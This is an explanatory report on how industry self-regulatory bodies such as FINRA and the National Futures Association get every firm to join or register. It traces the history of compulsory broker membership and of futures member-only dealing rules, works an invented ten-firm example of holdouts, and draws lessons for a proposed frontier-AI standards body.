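# How industry regulators are made to cover every firm, and what this means for AI developers

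## Why an industry enforcer needs every firm, and four ways to get them

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for the firms in its industry. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices stockbrokers. It has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion from industry fees, according to the legal researcher Thomas (2026) in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Congress has also used SROs for futures trading, power grid reliability and horse racing.

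Most American SROs work under a supervising agency, a government agency that approves their rules and hears appeals from their decisions. For FINRA this is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, the SEC must publish an SRO's application to register and let interested persons comment on it. Once registered, the SRO also submits its rule changes to the SEC. Minor changes take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. A rewritten rule must first go through public comment and approval, which often takes a few months. FINRA examines firms, investigates suspected violations, and can fine a firm, suspend it or bar it permanently. A firm that objects can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court.

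American courts apply a private nondelegation doctrine, which limits how much public power Congress may give to private parties. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, reads this doctrine as barring any SRO rule from taking effect without government approval. SROs therefore have a dual character. *The Dynamics of Self Regulatory Adjudication* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2025) describes them as private nonprofits that also act as deputies of the government. Some SROs, however, have no supervising agency, and their authority rests on their members' consent.

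This became a practical question for AI in 2026, when Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly began planning their own SRO, modeled on FINRA, after a version with federal oversight stalled (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). A body without government backing has no legal power to make other developers join. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

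### What a firm gains by staying out

A holdout is a firm that does the regulated activity but declines to join the body that polices it. Most obviously, it saves money on dues, compliance staff, tests and delays, but it also usually keeps much of what the members pay for. If an industry polices itself to win back public trust or to keep the legislature from stepping in, every firm benefits, including one that paid nothing. Nash observes that firms can enjoy many of the collective benefits of a trade association, such as the results of its lobbying, without joining. Economists call this free riding, and Lenox (2006) warns that it may lead firms to leave a private regulatory body and eventually cause the body to collapse.

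Lower costs also let the holdout charge less than the members, or reach the market sooner. Thomas writes that an AI company that spends more on safety releases its models later, loses customers, and risks losing the investors who pay for its next round of computing. He points to Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new releases and gave its competitors' speed as a reason.

Voluntary membership can also weaken discipline, because a member facing a heavy fine can resign instead of paying unless a law or contract prevents it. Scholars disagree about how much this matters. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe two camps. One holds that a body without explicit penalties will fill up with firms that want the credential without doing the work, while the other expects shame, shared norms and the exchange of good practice to keep members in line. Their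 study of a single program in the chemical industry favors the first camp. They add that antitrust rules often restrict the penalties competitors may impose on one another, so a voluntary body may have few sanctions available even before anyone resigns.

One British newspaper publisher left its industry's regulator. Publishers funded the Press Complaints Commission, which ruled on readers' complaints, through a voluntary levy collected by a second industry body, the Press Standards Board of Finance (PressBoF). Northern & Shell, the publisher of the *Daily Express*, the *Daily Star* and *OK!* magazine, paid no levy from January 2008 to the middle of February 2009. The shortfall was nearly £200,000, according to statements that PressBoF's secretary sent to its board (Raeburn, 2011), but the commission kept ruling on complaints about the Express papers. In late 2010 the publisher announced that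 it would leave because membership "no longer provides an overall benefit to the Group", a claim that PressBoF quoted and rejected in its reply. When persuasion failed, PressBoF excluded the publisher, which was the outcome the publisher wanted. Readers lost out because the commission stopped taking formal complaints about those titles and could only help people word a complaint and refer them to the publisher's own staff.

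### Ten firms and one holdout

An invented example shows when one firm's exit from an SRO leads others to leave. Ten firms sell the same service, each to 100 clients, at $100,000 per client per year. Serving a client costs $70,000 a year, so each firm has $3 million a year left before it pays for compliance. All ten belong to an SRO whose rules cost each member $1 million a year. Membership is also worth $1.75 million a year to a typical firm, because insurers charge members less and some clients hire only members. A typical firm therefore earns 3 − 1 + 1.75 = $3.75 million a year.

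One of the ten has clients who care little for the badge. Membership is worth only $0.5 million to this firm, and inside the SRO it earns $2.5 million. It resigns, which saves it $10,000 per client, and passes half of the saving on by charging $95,000. It has the staff to take on 36 more clients, and the lower price attracts them, four from each of the nine remaining members. The holdout now earns 136 × $25,000 = $3.4 million.

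Any other firm could also leave, serve 136 clients at the lower price, and earn $3.4 million. How tempting that is depends on what the firm earns as a member, which falls with every exit because more holdouts are then drawing clients from fewer members.

| Firms already outside | Clients left to each member | Typical member's profit if it stays | Its profit if it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $3.75m | $3.40m |
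| 1 | 96 | $3.63m | $3.40m |
| 2 | 91 | $3.48m | $3.40m |
| 3 | about 85 | $3.29m | $3.40m |
| 4 | 76 | $3.03m | $3.40m |

With one or two holdouts, a typical member still earns more by staying. But if a third firm leaves for its own reasons, such as a new owner or a bad year, the typical remaining member then earns more by leaving too. The fourth firm to leave gains about $110,000 a year, and the fifth about $370,000. Matching the holdouts' price from inside does not help, since a member that charged $95,000 and still paid for compliance would keep its 100 clients but earn only $3.25 million. Once all ten have left, the rules are gone and no firm is cheaper than the rest. Each has 100 clients again and earns $2.5 million, a third less than a typical firm earned when all ten belonged.

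The same figures cap the SRO's fines. A firm that looks one year ahead and is free to resign will pay no fine larger than what it would lose by leaving, which is $350,000 when all ten firms belong and $80,000 when two are outside. So holdouts weaken the SRO's discipline over its remaining members even before any of them leaves.

Real firms differ more than these do, which can stop the run early. King and Lenox give the example of DuPont, which is large enough to account for much of the chemical industry's reputation and so may gain by joining whether or not smaller firms do. A voluntary body can then survive with a core of large members, even if other firms stay outside and free-ride. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a firm outside the body can do.

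### Four ways to secure coverage

*Mandatory membership* is a legal rule that a firm may not do business unless it belongs to the SRO. In the example, a firm's profit outside the SRO falls from $3.4 million to zero, and expulsion, which Northern & Shell could disregard, would end the business. American brokers work under such a rule, though membership was optional for decades. The drawback is that a body in which established firms sit and vote also decides whether new competitors may enter the industry.

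*Statutory registration* is a legal duty to be listed with the enforcer and obey its rules, without having to become a member. The American power grid relies on it. A registered firm may have no vote in the enforcer and pay no membership dues, but it cannot escape the rules by resigning, because its duty does not come from membership. The holdout would therefore still pay the $1 million compliance cost. At the same low price and with the same 136 clients, it would earn $2.4 million instead of $3.4 million, which is less than a typical member earns in any row of the table.

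Under a *member-only dealing rule*, members may not do business with firms that should have joined but haven't. Futures firms in the United States are the standard case. The more of a holdout's business runs through member firms, the more pressure the rule puts on it. In the example, the rule would achieve nothing because the holdout sells directly to outside clients. If half of its 136 clients instead reached it through member firms, the rule would cut its profit to $1.7 million and it would rejoin. The rule also requires most of the industry to have joined already, since a firm can withstand a boycott by a few members.

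The last way is *voluntary membership backed by inducements*. No firm has to join, but members get an extra benefit, such as cheaper insurance or preference as government suppliers. American nuclear operators and chemical makers organized themselves without a legal duty to join. With three firms already outside, an extra benefit of a little over $110,000 a year would keep a typical member from becoming the fourth. Winning back the original holdout would take more than $900,000, because it places little value on the badge. An inducement large enough to keep the willing majority can therefore fail to attract the firm that the others worry about.

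*Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article, expects much of American AI governance in the near term to come from self-regulation. It relies on voluntary mechanisms of this kind: membership, certification and access to markets, reinforced by government purchasing. It treats antitrust law as the main limit on these mechanisms.

National law has trouble reaching a firm in another country, but a country can decide who sells inside its own borders. A *market-access condition* is a rule that lets a firm sell into a market only if it accepts the enforcer's authority. It can extend mandatory membership, statutory registration or a member-only dealing rule to foreign firms. A foreign firm may have to join or register before it sells, or find that no domestic member will trade with it until it joins. The enforcer need not give the firm a say in the rules. Thomas notes that foreign companies list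 their shares on American exchanges under rules they had no part in writing. The condition's force depends on how much the market is worth to the firm, and a company with no customers in the country can ignore it.

### Three questions to put to every case

A scheme can be strict on paper and still miss the firm that matters, so it helps to keep three questions apart.

Which firms are covered usually depends on a coverage threshold, a measurable cutoff based on something like plant size, revenue or the amount of computing used to train an AI model. Some schemes add designation, a decision to cover a named firm that falls outside the general threshold, which brings in firms that arrange their affairs to stay just below it. The threshold determines who bears the costs and, where covered firms become members, who votes on the rules. Thomas expects established firms to try to set it to their own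 advantage, so he would have the supervising agency set it.

The consequences for a firm that stays out vary from closure to fines, lost trading partners, or none at all. A broad definition of who is covered achieves little if a firm can stay out without consequence.

A firm may dispute that it is covered, claiming that it falls below the threshold or does a different kind of business. The SRO, the supervising agency or a court may rule on the claim. If the SRO makes the final decision, the firm's competitors may be deciding its case.

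The British press scheme did badly on all three counts. It covered only the publishers that chose to pay. A publisher that stopped paying lost the right to have the commission rule on complaints against it, which was little punishment. PressBoF, whose board consisted of senior executives from other newspaper and magazine companies, decided that Northern & Shell was no longer part of the scheme.

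## American brokers: from optional membership in 1938 to compulsory membership in 1983

An American brokerage that leaves FINRA usually has to close, whereas the publisher of the *Daily Express* left its regulator and went on printing newspapers. Federal law forbids most securities firms to trade unless they belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only general one. The Maloney Act of 1938 provided for associations such as FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), but it did not require firms to join, although people often trace the requirement to it. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983, after trying two weaker arrangements: a price disadvantage for outsiders, and then direct supervision of them by the SEC.

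### The price rule in the Maloney Act

The Act dealt with over-the-counter trading, which is trading in securities away from a stock exchange. The firms that do it are called broker-dealers because they trade both for customers (as brokers) and for themselves (as dealers). Eicher (1938), reporting on the bill for a House committee, described these markets as immense.

Exchanges already policed their own members, and Congress wanted over-the-counter dealers to do the same. William O. Douglas, then chairman of the SEC, said of the exchanges that the government should stay in the background, with a shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use" (quoted in an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank). The Maloney Act followed the same philosophy.

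U.S. Congress (1938) therefore made the Act's central clause permissive, so that an association of brokers or dealers "may be registered" with the SEC if it meets certain conditions. The association had to be large and widespread enough to do its job. It had to admit any over-the-counter broker or dealer, except firms with certain disciplinary records and firms outside whatever region or line of business the SEC let it specialize in. It had to give members fair representation in making its rules and choosing its officers, and those rules could not fix prices, commissions or profits. It also had to punish members that broke its rules, with penalties up to expulsion. The Act did not require dealers to join an association in order to trade.

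A dealer outside the association was still subject to the SEC, which could revoke its registration, and to the Act's ban on fraud in over-the-counter trades, but it escaped the association's dues, inspections and rules of conduct. To make staying out less attractive, Congress let an association forbid its members to give non-member dealers better prices, commissions or terms than they gave the general public. Dealers usually sell to one another at a discount so the buyer can profit on resale. Under such a rule, members could still give this discount to each other but not to non-members.

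Suppose a $10,000 bond sells to the public at face value and to members at 97% of face value. A member buys it for $9,700, resells it for $10,000 and keeps $300. A non-member pays $10,000, so it earns nothing if it resells at that price, and it still has to pay its staff. If it charges $10,100, the customer can buy the bond from any member for $100 less.

The rule has the same effect when a customer is selling. Suppose members pay the public 96 for the bond and pay one another 97. A member can buy the bond from a customer at 96 and resell it to another member at 97. A non-member can get only 96 from a member, so to make any profit it must offer its customer less than the 96 a member would pay.

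The pressure on a dealer to join depended on where it got its bonds. A dealer that buys $10 million of bonds a year from members and resells them all gains about $300,000 by joining, so it will join if dues and compliance cost less than that. A dealer of the same size that buys only a tenth of its bonds from members gains about $30,000 and may prefer to stay out. The rule therefore put the most pressure on small dealers that depended on larger firms for their supply. It had little effect on firms that had their own source of securities or whose customers never compared prices.

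The Maloney Act provision was also milder than the rule in the futures industry, which forbids members to deal with non-members at all. A non-member could always trade with members, but only at retail prices. The provision is still in the U.S. Code, although Congress renumbered it in 1975 and reworded it to cover a "nonmember professional".

Most firms joined, but some were still outside after nearly 25 years of inducements. In 1962 the NASD had about 4,750 members among 5,785 registered broker-dealers, or 82%. Some of the rest worked on the floor of an exchange and did very little over-the-counter business, so fewer than 18% of firms were real holdouts. Members may also have joined for reasons other than price, such as reputation, and the figures don't show how much each reason mattered.

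### SECO: direct supervision by the SEC

By 1964 a significant number of over-the-counter firms had avoided the duties of NASD members by not joining, according to an SEC chairman's account to the Senate (Shad 1983). Congress considered the obvious remedy, compulsory membership, but a few broker-dealers with ties to insurance companies objected. They sold shares in investment funds and expected an association full of traditional brokerages to neglect their needs, which is the usual fear of firms that must join a body run by their competitors.

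The U.S. Congress' *Securities Acts Amendments of 1964* (1964), which became law on August 20 of that year, let dealers choose between joining the NASD and being regulated directly by the SEC. The second option became known as SECO, for "SEC only". In 1965 the SEC issued rules on qualifications and fees for the firms that chose it.

SECO was close to statutory registration, except that a government agency enforced the rules. It removed most of the financial reason for staying out of the NASD. By Shad's account, a SECO firm faced basically the same requirements and charges as an NASD member, so it saved little on compliance, unlike the holdout in the example of the ten firms. The firm mainly gained a regulator that its competitors did not run.

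The drawback was that the SEC now had to do an association's work for a small part of the industry. In early 1983 about 12% of the active broker-dealers that could choose SECO were using it. The program covered about 600 firms, according to the SEC's annual report (1984), and about 18,000 people. Most of these people worked for two or three large firms (Shad's statement gives both numbers) that had already decided to move to the NASD. Once those firms left, SECO would cover only about 3,000 people, or roughly five per firm, and each firm would still need its own supervision and inspections.

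Shad asked Congress to end the program, partly because it took up SEC staff time, though he gave no dollar figure for this. An internal study had concluded that SECO duplicated the NASD's work and drew staff away from more serious problems, and that treating SECO and NASD firms equally would take even more staff. The SEC was stretched. Its staff shrank by 3% between fiscal 1981 and fiscal 1983, while the number of broker-dealer reports it processed rose by 16%. The congressional auditor GAO later found that the number of registered broker-dealers grew by 64% between 1980 and 1984, while the SEC's staff for overseeing SROs fell by 9%.

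Shad said an even more compelling reason was that an SRO is often better than a government agency at setting ethical standards, and can supervise conduct that the agency cannot reach. He offered less support for this claim than for the one about cost, and he was speaking for an agency that wanted to hand over a task. By then the insurance firms' old objection was much weaker, because most insurance companies that sold fund shares had joined the NASD voluntarily. The NASD also made the move easier for SECO firms that switched early by waiving their initial membership fees and most of the qualifying exams, and by keeping paperwork to a minimum.

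The 1983 change moved supervision of the firms under SECO from a government agency to an industry body funded by its members' fees. Those firms were already regulated, so Congress did not make membership compulsory in order to bring unregulated firms under supervision.

### What Congress required in 1983

The bill passed the House on May 17, 1983 and the Senate on May 25, and became law on June 6. Its membership provision took effect six months later, in December. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 98-38* (1983) bars a broker or dealer that has to register with the SEC from trading in securities, or trying to persuade anyone else to trade, unless it belongs to a registered securities association. The law itself exempts only a firm that trades solely on an exchange of which it is a member. The membership rule is section 15(b)(8) of the Securities Exchange Act.

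Most firms therefore cannot legally keep trading if they resign from the association. By 1985 virtually every American broker-dealer that served the public belonged to the NASD, according to *A Practitioner's Guide for Entrance to NASD Membership*.

Congress let dealers join any registered association rather than naming the NASD in the membership rule. Dissatisfied firms could in principle found a second association, but nobody has done so for the general securities business. The National Futures Association is also registered, but only to regulate members that deal in futures on securities. In practice, dealers required to join an association have always had to join the NASD or its successor.

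Compulsory membership could give established firms power over new competitors, which is a concern of antitrust law. Under the Maloney Act, an applicant rejected by an association could appeal to the SEC, which could order the association to admit it. This safeguard matters more now that a refusal keeps a firm out of business. Congress also gave the power to grant exemptions to the SEC rather than the association. Under section 15(b)(9), the SEC may exempt a firm or class of firms from membership if it finds this consistent with the public interest and the protection of investors. One such exemption later allowed some very large traders not to join.

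### Rule 15b9-1: an exemption that outgrew its purpose

The exemption predates the duty to join. In 1965, while setting up SECO, the SEC noticed that some non-members were exchange floor traders who occasionally traded over the counter, and that most earned a trivial amount from it. So it exempted any firm that belonged to an exchange, carried no customer accounts, and earned no more than $1,000 a year from trading outside its own exchange. The SEC's *Exemption for Certain Exchange Members* (2023), which narrowed the exemption, describes this history.

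In 1976 the SEC let firms stop counting income from trading for their own accounts, known as proprietary trading, toward the $1,000 limit, as long as they traded with or through another registered broker-dealer. In November 1983, just before membership became compulsory, the SEC kept the exemption and renumbered it Rule 15b9-1.

The 1976 change removed any limit on size. For example, a firm that belongs to one exchange and has no customers could trade $1 billion of shares off the exchange through a registered broker, make $5 million, and still not have to join, because proprietary income does not count toward the $1,000 limit. A small floor trader who earned $1,001 in commissions on over-the-counter trades would have to join.

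This hardly mattered while exchange members worked mainly on one trading floor. By 2023 the United States had 24 exchanges and many off-exchange venues, and some proprietary firms traded across all of them by computer at very high speed. The SEC counted the broker-dealers that belonged to an exchange but not to FINRA, and measured their trading in two months. The dollar amounts include purchases and sales.

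| | September 2022 | April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange members outside FINRA | 73 | 64 |
| Of these, firms that placed orders in listed shares | 53 | 45 |
| Their off-exchange trading in listed shares | $440 billion | $405 billion |
| As a share of all such trading | 5.1% | 5.6% |
| Their trading on exchanges they did not belong to | $311 billion | $262 billion |
| Off-exchange trading by the largest of them | $180 billion | $222 billion |

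In April 2023, twelve of the 64 firms did 90% of the group's off-exchange trading in listed shares. One firm did 3.1% of all such trading in the country, yet it was outside FINRA under an exemption that the SEC had written for people with trivial side income. In 2022, seven of the 64 traded over $6 trillion of US Treasury securities on the larger electronic platforms, about 3.7% of all the Treasury trading that FINRA's reporting system recorded.

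These firms still had a regulator, because every exchange is an SRO for its own members. But an exchange mostly watches its own market, and the trading in question happened elsewhere. Some exchanges hired FINRA to fill the gap. FINRA applied each exchange's rules as that exchange interpreted them, and the exchange made the final decision. Either side could let the contract lapse. The contracts did not cover Treasury securities, all of which trade off-exchange, so no SRO directly supervised the exempt firms in that market. FINRA's members had to report their Treasury trades, but the exempt firms did not, so a trade between two exempt firms could go unreported.

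FINRA told the SEC that non-member firms were potential respondents in 5% of the market investigations it ran in 2020 and 2021. This was close to their share of off-exchange stock trading, so it does not suggest that they broke the rules more often than members did. FINRA's main difficulty was that it could not open an examination or bring a case on its own authority when its surveillance turned up a suspicious trade by one of these firms.

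### The dispute over closing the gap

The SEC first proposed to narrow the exemption in 2015. It tried again in July 2022 and published a final rule on September 7, 2023. Trading firms such as Virtu and Group One opposed the change, as did the exchange operator Cboe. They argued that exchanges already supervised these firms and could cooperate with one another when trading crossed markets. They added that a newer database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, let exchanges see what their members did elsewhere. In their view, FINRA would duplicate existing work at the firms' expense. Opponents also complained that FINRA's application form required information the firms had already given to the SEC and the exchanges.

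The SEC replied that seeing a trade in a database does not give FINRA power over the firm that made it. When a firm belongs to several SROs, the SEC can limit duplication by assigning one of them to examine the firm on a given subject and relieving the others of that duty. Many broker-dealers already belonged to both an exchange and FINRA, so the new members would bear the same burden as these competitors.

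FINRA, which supported the change, stood to gain members and fees. The exempt firms stood to pay those fees, and the exchanges had their own role as supervisors to defend. Nasdaq, which runs exchanges, nonetheless supported compulsory membership for broker-dealers that traded off-exchange or in bonds, though it thought FINRA membership unnecessary for some proprietary traders. The opponents had a stronger case about options traders. The exempt firms accounted for 16% to 27% of daily options volume in 2022, but they did nearly all of that trading on exchanges to which they belonged.

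The final rule abolished the $1,000 allowance and the exclusion for proprietary trading, and replaced them with two small exemptions. One covers orders that an exchange sends to another market because the law requires it to protect a better price there. The other covers the share trades in a combined order for shares and options.

Firms had until September 6, 2024 to comply with the amended rule. A proprietary trading firm must now either join FINRA or trade only on exchanges where it is a member, apart from the two exempt kinds of trade. Every broker-dealer must belong to some SRO, but only those that trade more widely must join FINRA. The SEC's counts of firms date from before the deadline, so they show the size of the gap but not how well the new rule closed it.

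An exemption can thus undo part of a strict membership rule. The SEC had defined this exemption by the kind of income a firm earned, with no limit on the amount of that income. When the industry changed, firms far larger than the SEC had in mind qualified without rearranging their business. The final rule correcting the exemption came eight years after the first proposal to do so.

### When expulsion closes the business

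Under the Maloney Act, an expelled dealer lost its discount on trades with members, but it could keep trading as a non-member unless the SEC also revoked its registration. Now an expelled firm must close unless it can survive by trading only on an exchange it belongs to. This also makes smaller penalties easier to collect. In the example of the ten firms, once resigning means closing, the largest fine a typical member would pay rises from $350,000 to nearly $3.75 million, its whole yearly profit.

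Under the Maloney Act, a member that asked the SEC to review its expulsion stayed in the association until the SEC had decided. The law no longer provides this automatic delay, although a firm now has far more to lose from expulsion.

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit restored a similar delay for one firm on November 22, 2024. FINRA may not expel Alpine in an expedited proceeding until the SEC has fully reviewed the case or the time to request a review has run out, according to the law firm Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* (2024). The court thought that expulsion without such a review likely violates the private nondelegation doctrine, and it treated expulsion differently from other penalties because winning an appeal cannot restore a firm that has had to close, as the legal blog Notice & Comment explains. The decision is a preliminary injunction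 from a divided panel, and Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024) stresses that it leaves Alpine's main constitutional challenges open.

The drawback of waiting for SEC review is that a firm FINRA considers unfit can keep trading in the meantime. The Cato Institute essay predicts the same difficulty for an AI regulator modeled on FINRA. If developers needed the regulator's certificate to release a model, withdrawing it could shut a company out of the market. The essay therefore proposes that a withdrawal take effect only after a federal agency has reviewed it, with statutory deadlines to keep the review short.

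## Futures firms: members who may not deal with non-members

The Maloney Act let an association's members deny outsiders a discount. The futures industry went further by barring members from handling an outsider's customer business at all. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as wheat or a government bond, at a fixed price on a later date. The industry's SRO is the National Futures Association (NFA), which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervises.

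NFA cannot enforce its rules against a firm that has not joined. It reached most of the industry through two rules that work together. CFTC Rule 170.15, from 1983, requires brokers that hold customers' money to join, and for almost thirty years the CFTC required no other kind of firm to do so. NFA's Bylaw 1101, adopted in 1981, forbids members to do customer business with firms that should be registered members but are not.

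### How the brokers bring in everyone else

The brokers in Rule 170.15, called futures commission merchants, take customers' orders and hold the deposits that back those orders. An adviser that directs its clients' futures trades needs such a broker to carry the accounts. So does an introducing broker, which finds customers and passes on their orders but does not hold their money.

Rule 170.15 requires every broker that holds customers' money to be a member, so Bylaw 1101 leaves non-members with no broker to take their orders. Without the rule, non-members could have used non-member brokers, and the bylaw might only have split the market in two. Together, the two rules make brokers gatekeepers, a role that cloud providers could play for AI developers. Both rules make an exception for certain securities brokers that handle futures on securities.

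Under the 2009 version of NFA's *Bylaws*, a member may not "carry an account, accept an order or handle a transaction" in futures for a non-member that has to register with the CFTC and is acting for someone else. NFA's board can exempt a non-member by resolution. The ban also covers dealing with suspended members, so a suspension cuts a firm off from the rest of the industry. A member whose dues are 30 days late is treated as having asked to withdraw, so a futures firm that withheld its dues, as Northern & Shell withheld its levy, would soon lose its broker.

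Each firm that joins must then apply the same test to its own trading partners. According to Molesworth's *National Futures Association Bylaw 1101* (2016), for example, a broker does business with a non-member when it clears trades for an adviser's clients, and an investment fund's operator does so when it accepts another fund as an investor. In 1983, the CFTC said it expected the two rules together "to assure essentially complete NFA membership" among futures professionals, as quoted in its *Membership in a Registered Futures Association* (2015).

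### What happens when a non-member approaches a broker

Suppose an adviser that has not joined NFA manages $10 million in futures accounts for 20 clients and charges them 2% a year, or $200,000 in total. It asks a member broker to carry the accounts and take its orders.

The broker first has to work out whether the adviser must register with the CFTC, because the bylaw applies only to firms that must. One exemption covers advisers that neither direct client accounts nor tailor their advice to particular clients, such as newsletter writers. This adviser directs accounts, so it would need a different exemption to avoid registering.

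The broker then searches BASIC, NFA's public database. If BASIC does not show the adviser as a member, the broker asks which exemption the adviser claims and checks it. The broker must turn away an adviser that has neither membership nor an exemption. Even if an adviser is registered, a member broker may not take its futures orders until it also joins NFA, according to Skadden's *CFTC Extends RFA Membership Requirement to IBs, CPOs and CTAs*.

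Joining costs a firm much less than losing its business. A firm applies for membership by ticking a box on its CFTC registration form. In 2015 an adviser's dues were $750 a year, and the CFTC put the extra compliance cost at no more than $2,950 in the first year, for a total of at most $3,700. James Lovely, a lawyer who commented on the CFTC's plans, thought outside legal and compliance help could easily cost a small adviser $15,000 to $20,000 a year. Even at Lovely's figure, the adviser in the example has good reason to join, because without a broker it loses the whole $200,000.

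If the broker takes the orders anyway, NFA can bring a disciplinary case against it. The bylaw's wording makes a member liable even for an honest mistake. Molesworth explains that in practice NFA asks whether the member knew or should have known that the other firm was required to register, and takes account of careful checks made in good faith. An adviser's contractual promise that it is registered does not protect a broker that never checked. In 2012 NFA told members to repeat the check on each counterparty every year.

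This arrangement means NFA does not have to find every outsider itself, because outsiders come to its members for service. The members do the work instead, and they duplicate much of it. For example, if an exempt fund has accounts at five brokers, all five check the same exemption every year.

The CFTC limits NFA's control over who may join. Under the eCFR's *Part 170—Registered Futures Associations*, dues may not act as a barrier to entry, no single group of members may dominate the board, and a rejected applicant must have a fair chance to answer the grounds for rejection. The applicant can appeal within NFA and then to the CFTC. These appeals cover only NFA's decisions, so an adviser whose broker has misread an exemption and refuses its orders has to persuade that broker or find another.

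### Penalties for members that did not check

NFA fined Interactive Brokers, a futures commission merchant, $300,000 in 2012. The firm also had to improve its written procedures. According to Molesworth's summary of the complaint, it had let operators of commodity pools (funds that trade futures with money from several investors) trade through it although they were neither registered nor exempt. NFA blamed inadequate procedures and said that the staff who reviewed new accounts had not looked closely enough into the applicants' status.

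TNT Investments paid $75,000 in a 2010 case. It was registered as a pool operator, an adviser and an introducing broker. NFA alleged that TNT took customers from a firm that should have registered as an introducing broker, let those customers invest in its pools, and paid the firm referral fees.

In both cases, NFA fined members. It had no power to fine the unregistered firms they dealt with, though the CFTC can take action against a firm for failing to register. Under the bylaw, an outsider risks only the loss of its trading partners, and the size of that risk depends on how well members check the firms they deal with.

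### Exempt pool operators and foreign brokers

The bylaw covers only firms that have to register with the CFTC, so every CFTC exemption from registration is also a way to stay outside NFA. Many pool operators use an exemption, and a common one is for funds that trade only a small amount of futures.

Most of these exemptions lapse unless the firm affirms each year that it still qualifies. The deadline is 60 days after the calendar year ends, which was March 2, 2026 for the latest round, according to Willkie's *Annual CFTC and NFA Regulatory Reminders* (2025). NFA withdraws unaffirmed exemptions the next day. Alston & Bird (2025) warn that an unregistered manager that misses the deadline could face CFTC enforcement and trouble with the NFA members it deals with.

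A customer that misses one form can therefore become one that members may not serve. NFA has softened this with a grace period. Lofchie reports in *NFA Issues Notice Regarding CPO/CTA Exemption from Registration* that in 2016 members could keep dealing with previously exempt firms until March 31 without breaking the bylaw, if they took reasonable steps to find out the firms' status. NFA had given similar relief in 2014. The grace period protects members from punishment for someone else's late paperwork, but it also lets a firm that has lost its exemption keep trading for about a month.

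The checks became harder in 2024, when NFA stopped showing exempt non-members in BASIC. Members must now log in to a separate NFA system and open a spreadsheet, which NFA updates every weekday night, according to McDermott's *CFTC/NFA Update* (2024). Investors who used to look up a fund's exemption in BASIC may have to ask the manager for a screenshot. One exemption, for managers of a family's own money, requires no filing with NFA, so a broker cannot confirm it from the spreadsheet.

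A listed exemption can also be false, because the firm itself claims it. Finance Magnates' *NFA Fines US Broker, Coquest, $275,000 for Compliance Failure* describes a case that partly concerned a pool called Woodbine. Investors had put about $2 million into Woodbine, including more than $400,000 from people who had no role in running the pool and no family tie to anyone who did. NFA alleged that Coquest and one of its principals, Vassallo, had negligently told it that Woodbine qualified for an exemption. It also alleged that Vassallo had facilitated a decade-long breach of Bylaw 1101, first at another member firm and then at Coquest. A check against NFA's list would not have exposed the problem, and the people who should have been checking were close to the pool themselves.

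Foreign brokers can stay outside NFA if the CFTC grants them an exemption from registration under Part 30 of its rules, which covers futures traded on foreign exchanges for customers in the United States. NFA's definition of futures includes these trades, so members may not deal with a foreign broker that must register but has not joined. They may deal with a broker that has a Part 30 exemption, even if it never joins. BASIC lists these exempt firms, so their status is easier to confirm than that of an exempt American pool operator. But a listing shows only that the CFTC has excused the firm from registering, and does not give NFA authority over it.

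### Why the CFTC added direct duties to join

In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the 2008 crisis, exposed another gap by bringing swaps under the CFTC. A swap is a private contract in which two parties exchange payments, for example a fixed interest rate for a variable one. Advisers, introducing brokers and pool operators that dealt in swaps now had to register with the CFTC, but Bylaw 1101 applied only to futures. A pool operator that traded only swaps could therefore register without joining NFA, and NFA members could trade with it without breaking the bylaw.

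The CFTC responded with direct orders to join.

| Firm | What it does | Rule that makes it join | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures commission merchant | Takes futures orders and holds customers' money | 170.15 | 1983 |
| Swap dealer or major swap participant | Deals in swaps, or holds very large positions in them | 170.16 | 2012 |
| Introducing broker | Finds customers and passes on their orders | 170.17 | 2015 |
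| Pool operator | Runs a fund that trades futures or swaps | 170.17 | 2015 |
| Trading adviser | Advises clients on futures or swaps, or directs their accounts | 170.17 | 2015 |

In June 2015 the CFTC counted 700 registered firms that were not NFA members. Of these, 573 were registered only as trading advisers, and only about six of those advisers (1%) reported directing client accounts. This suggests that the bylaw had worked well on registered advisers that placed trades for clients. The advisers that had not joined mostly gave advice without handling accounts, so they did not need a member broker to take orders. The count does not include firms that should have registered but had not.

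Rule 170.17 therefore changed less than its wording suggests. Zwirb's *CFTC Requires Membership in NFA* points out that registered pool operators and advisers already had to join if they managed customers' futures accounts. The CFTC estimated that the new rule would require 296 firms to join, excluding 138 firms that were already giving up their registration and 266 advisers that it assumed would qualify for an exception.

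That exception is for newsletter writers and similar advisers. NFA asked for it because its rules mostly concern the treatment of clients and had little relevance to such firms, even though NFA would have gained members and dues without the exception. Lovely objected to the rule on behalf of a wider group of advisers, who had registered to be legally safe although they did not have to. He predicted that many would drop their registration if it meant having to join NFA. The CFTC kept the duty to join for advisers that direct clients' accounts or tailor their advice, and admitted that it could not estimate how many would leave.

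The CFTC also wanted to save its own staff time, as the SEC had when it ended the SECO program. Registered firms outside NFA were still subject to CFTC rules, so the CFTC had to supervise them itself. The law allowed it to charge them for the extra work, but it had not set a fee by 2015, so registered non-members paid neither NFA dues nor the cost of their own supervision.

NFA could perhaps have closed the gap by extending its bylaw to swaps. It already had a parallel rule for currency trading, which forbids members even to pay commissions to, or receive them from, outsiders that should have registered. But a ban on dealing depends on each member noticing that a counterparty should have joined, whereas a direct duty to join binds the firm whoever it trades with. A direct duty also applies the same test to futures and swaps, and the CFTC gave consistent treatment as one of its aims.

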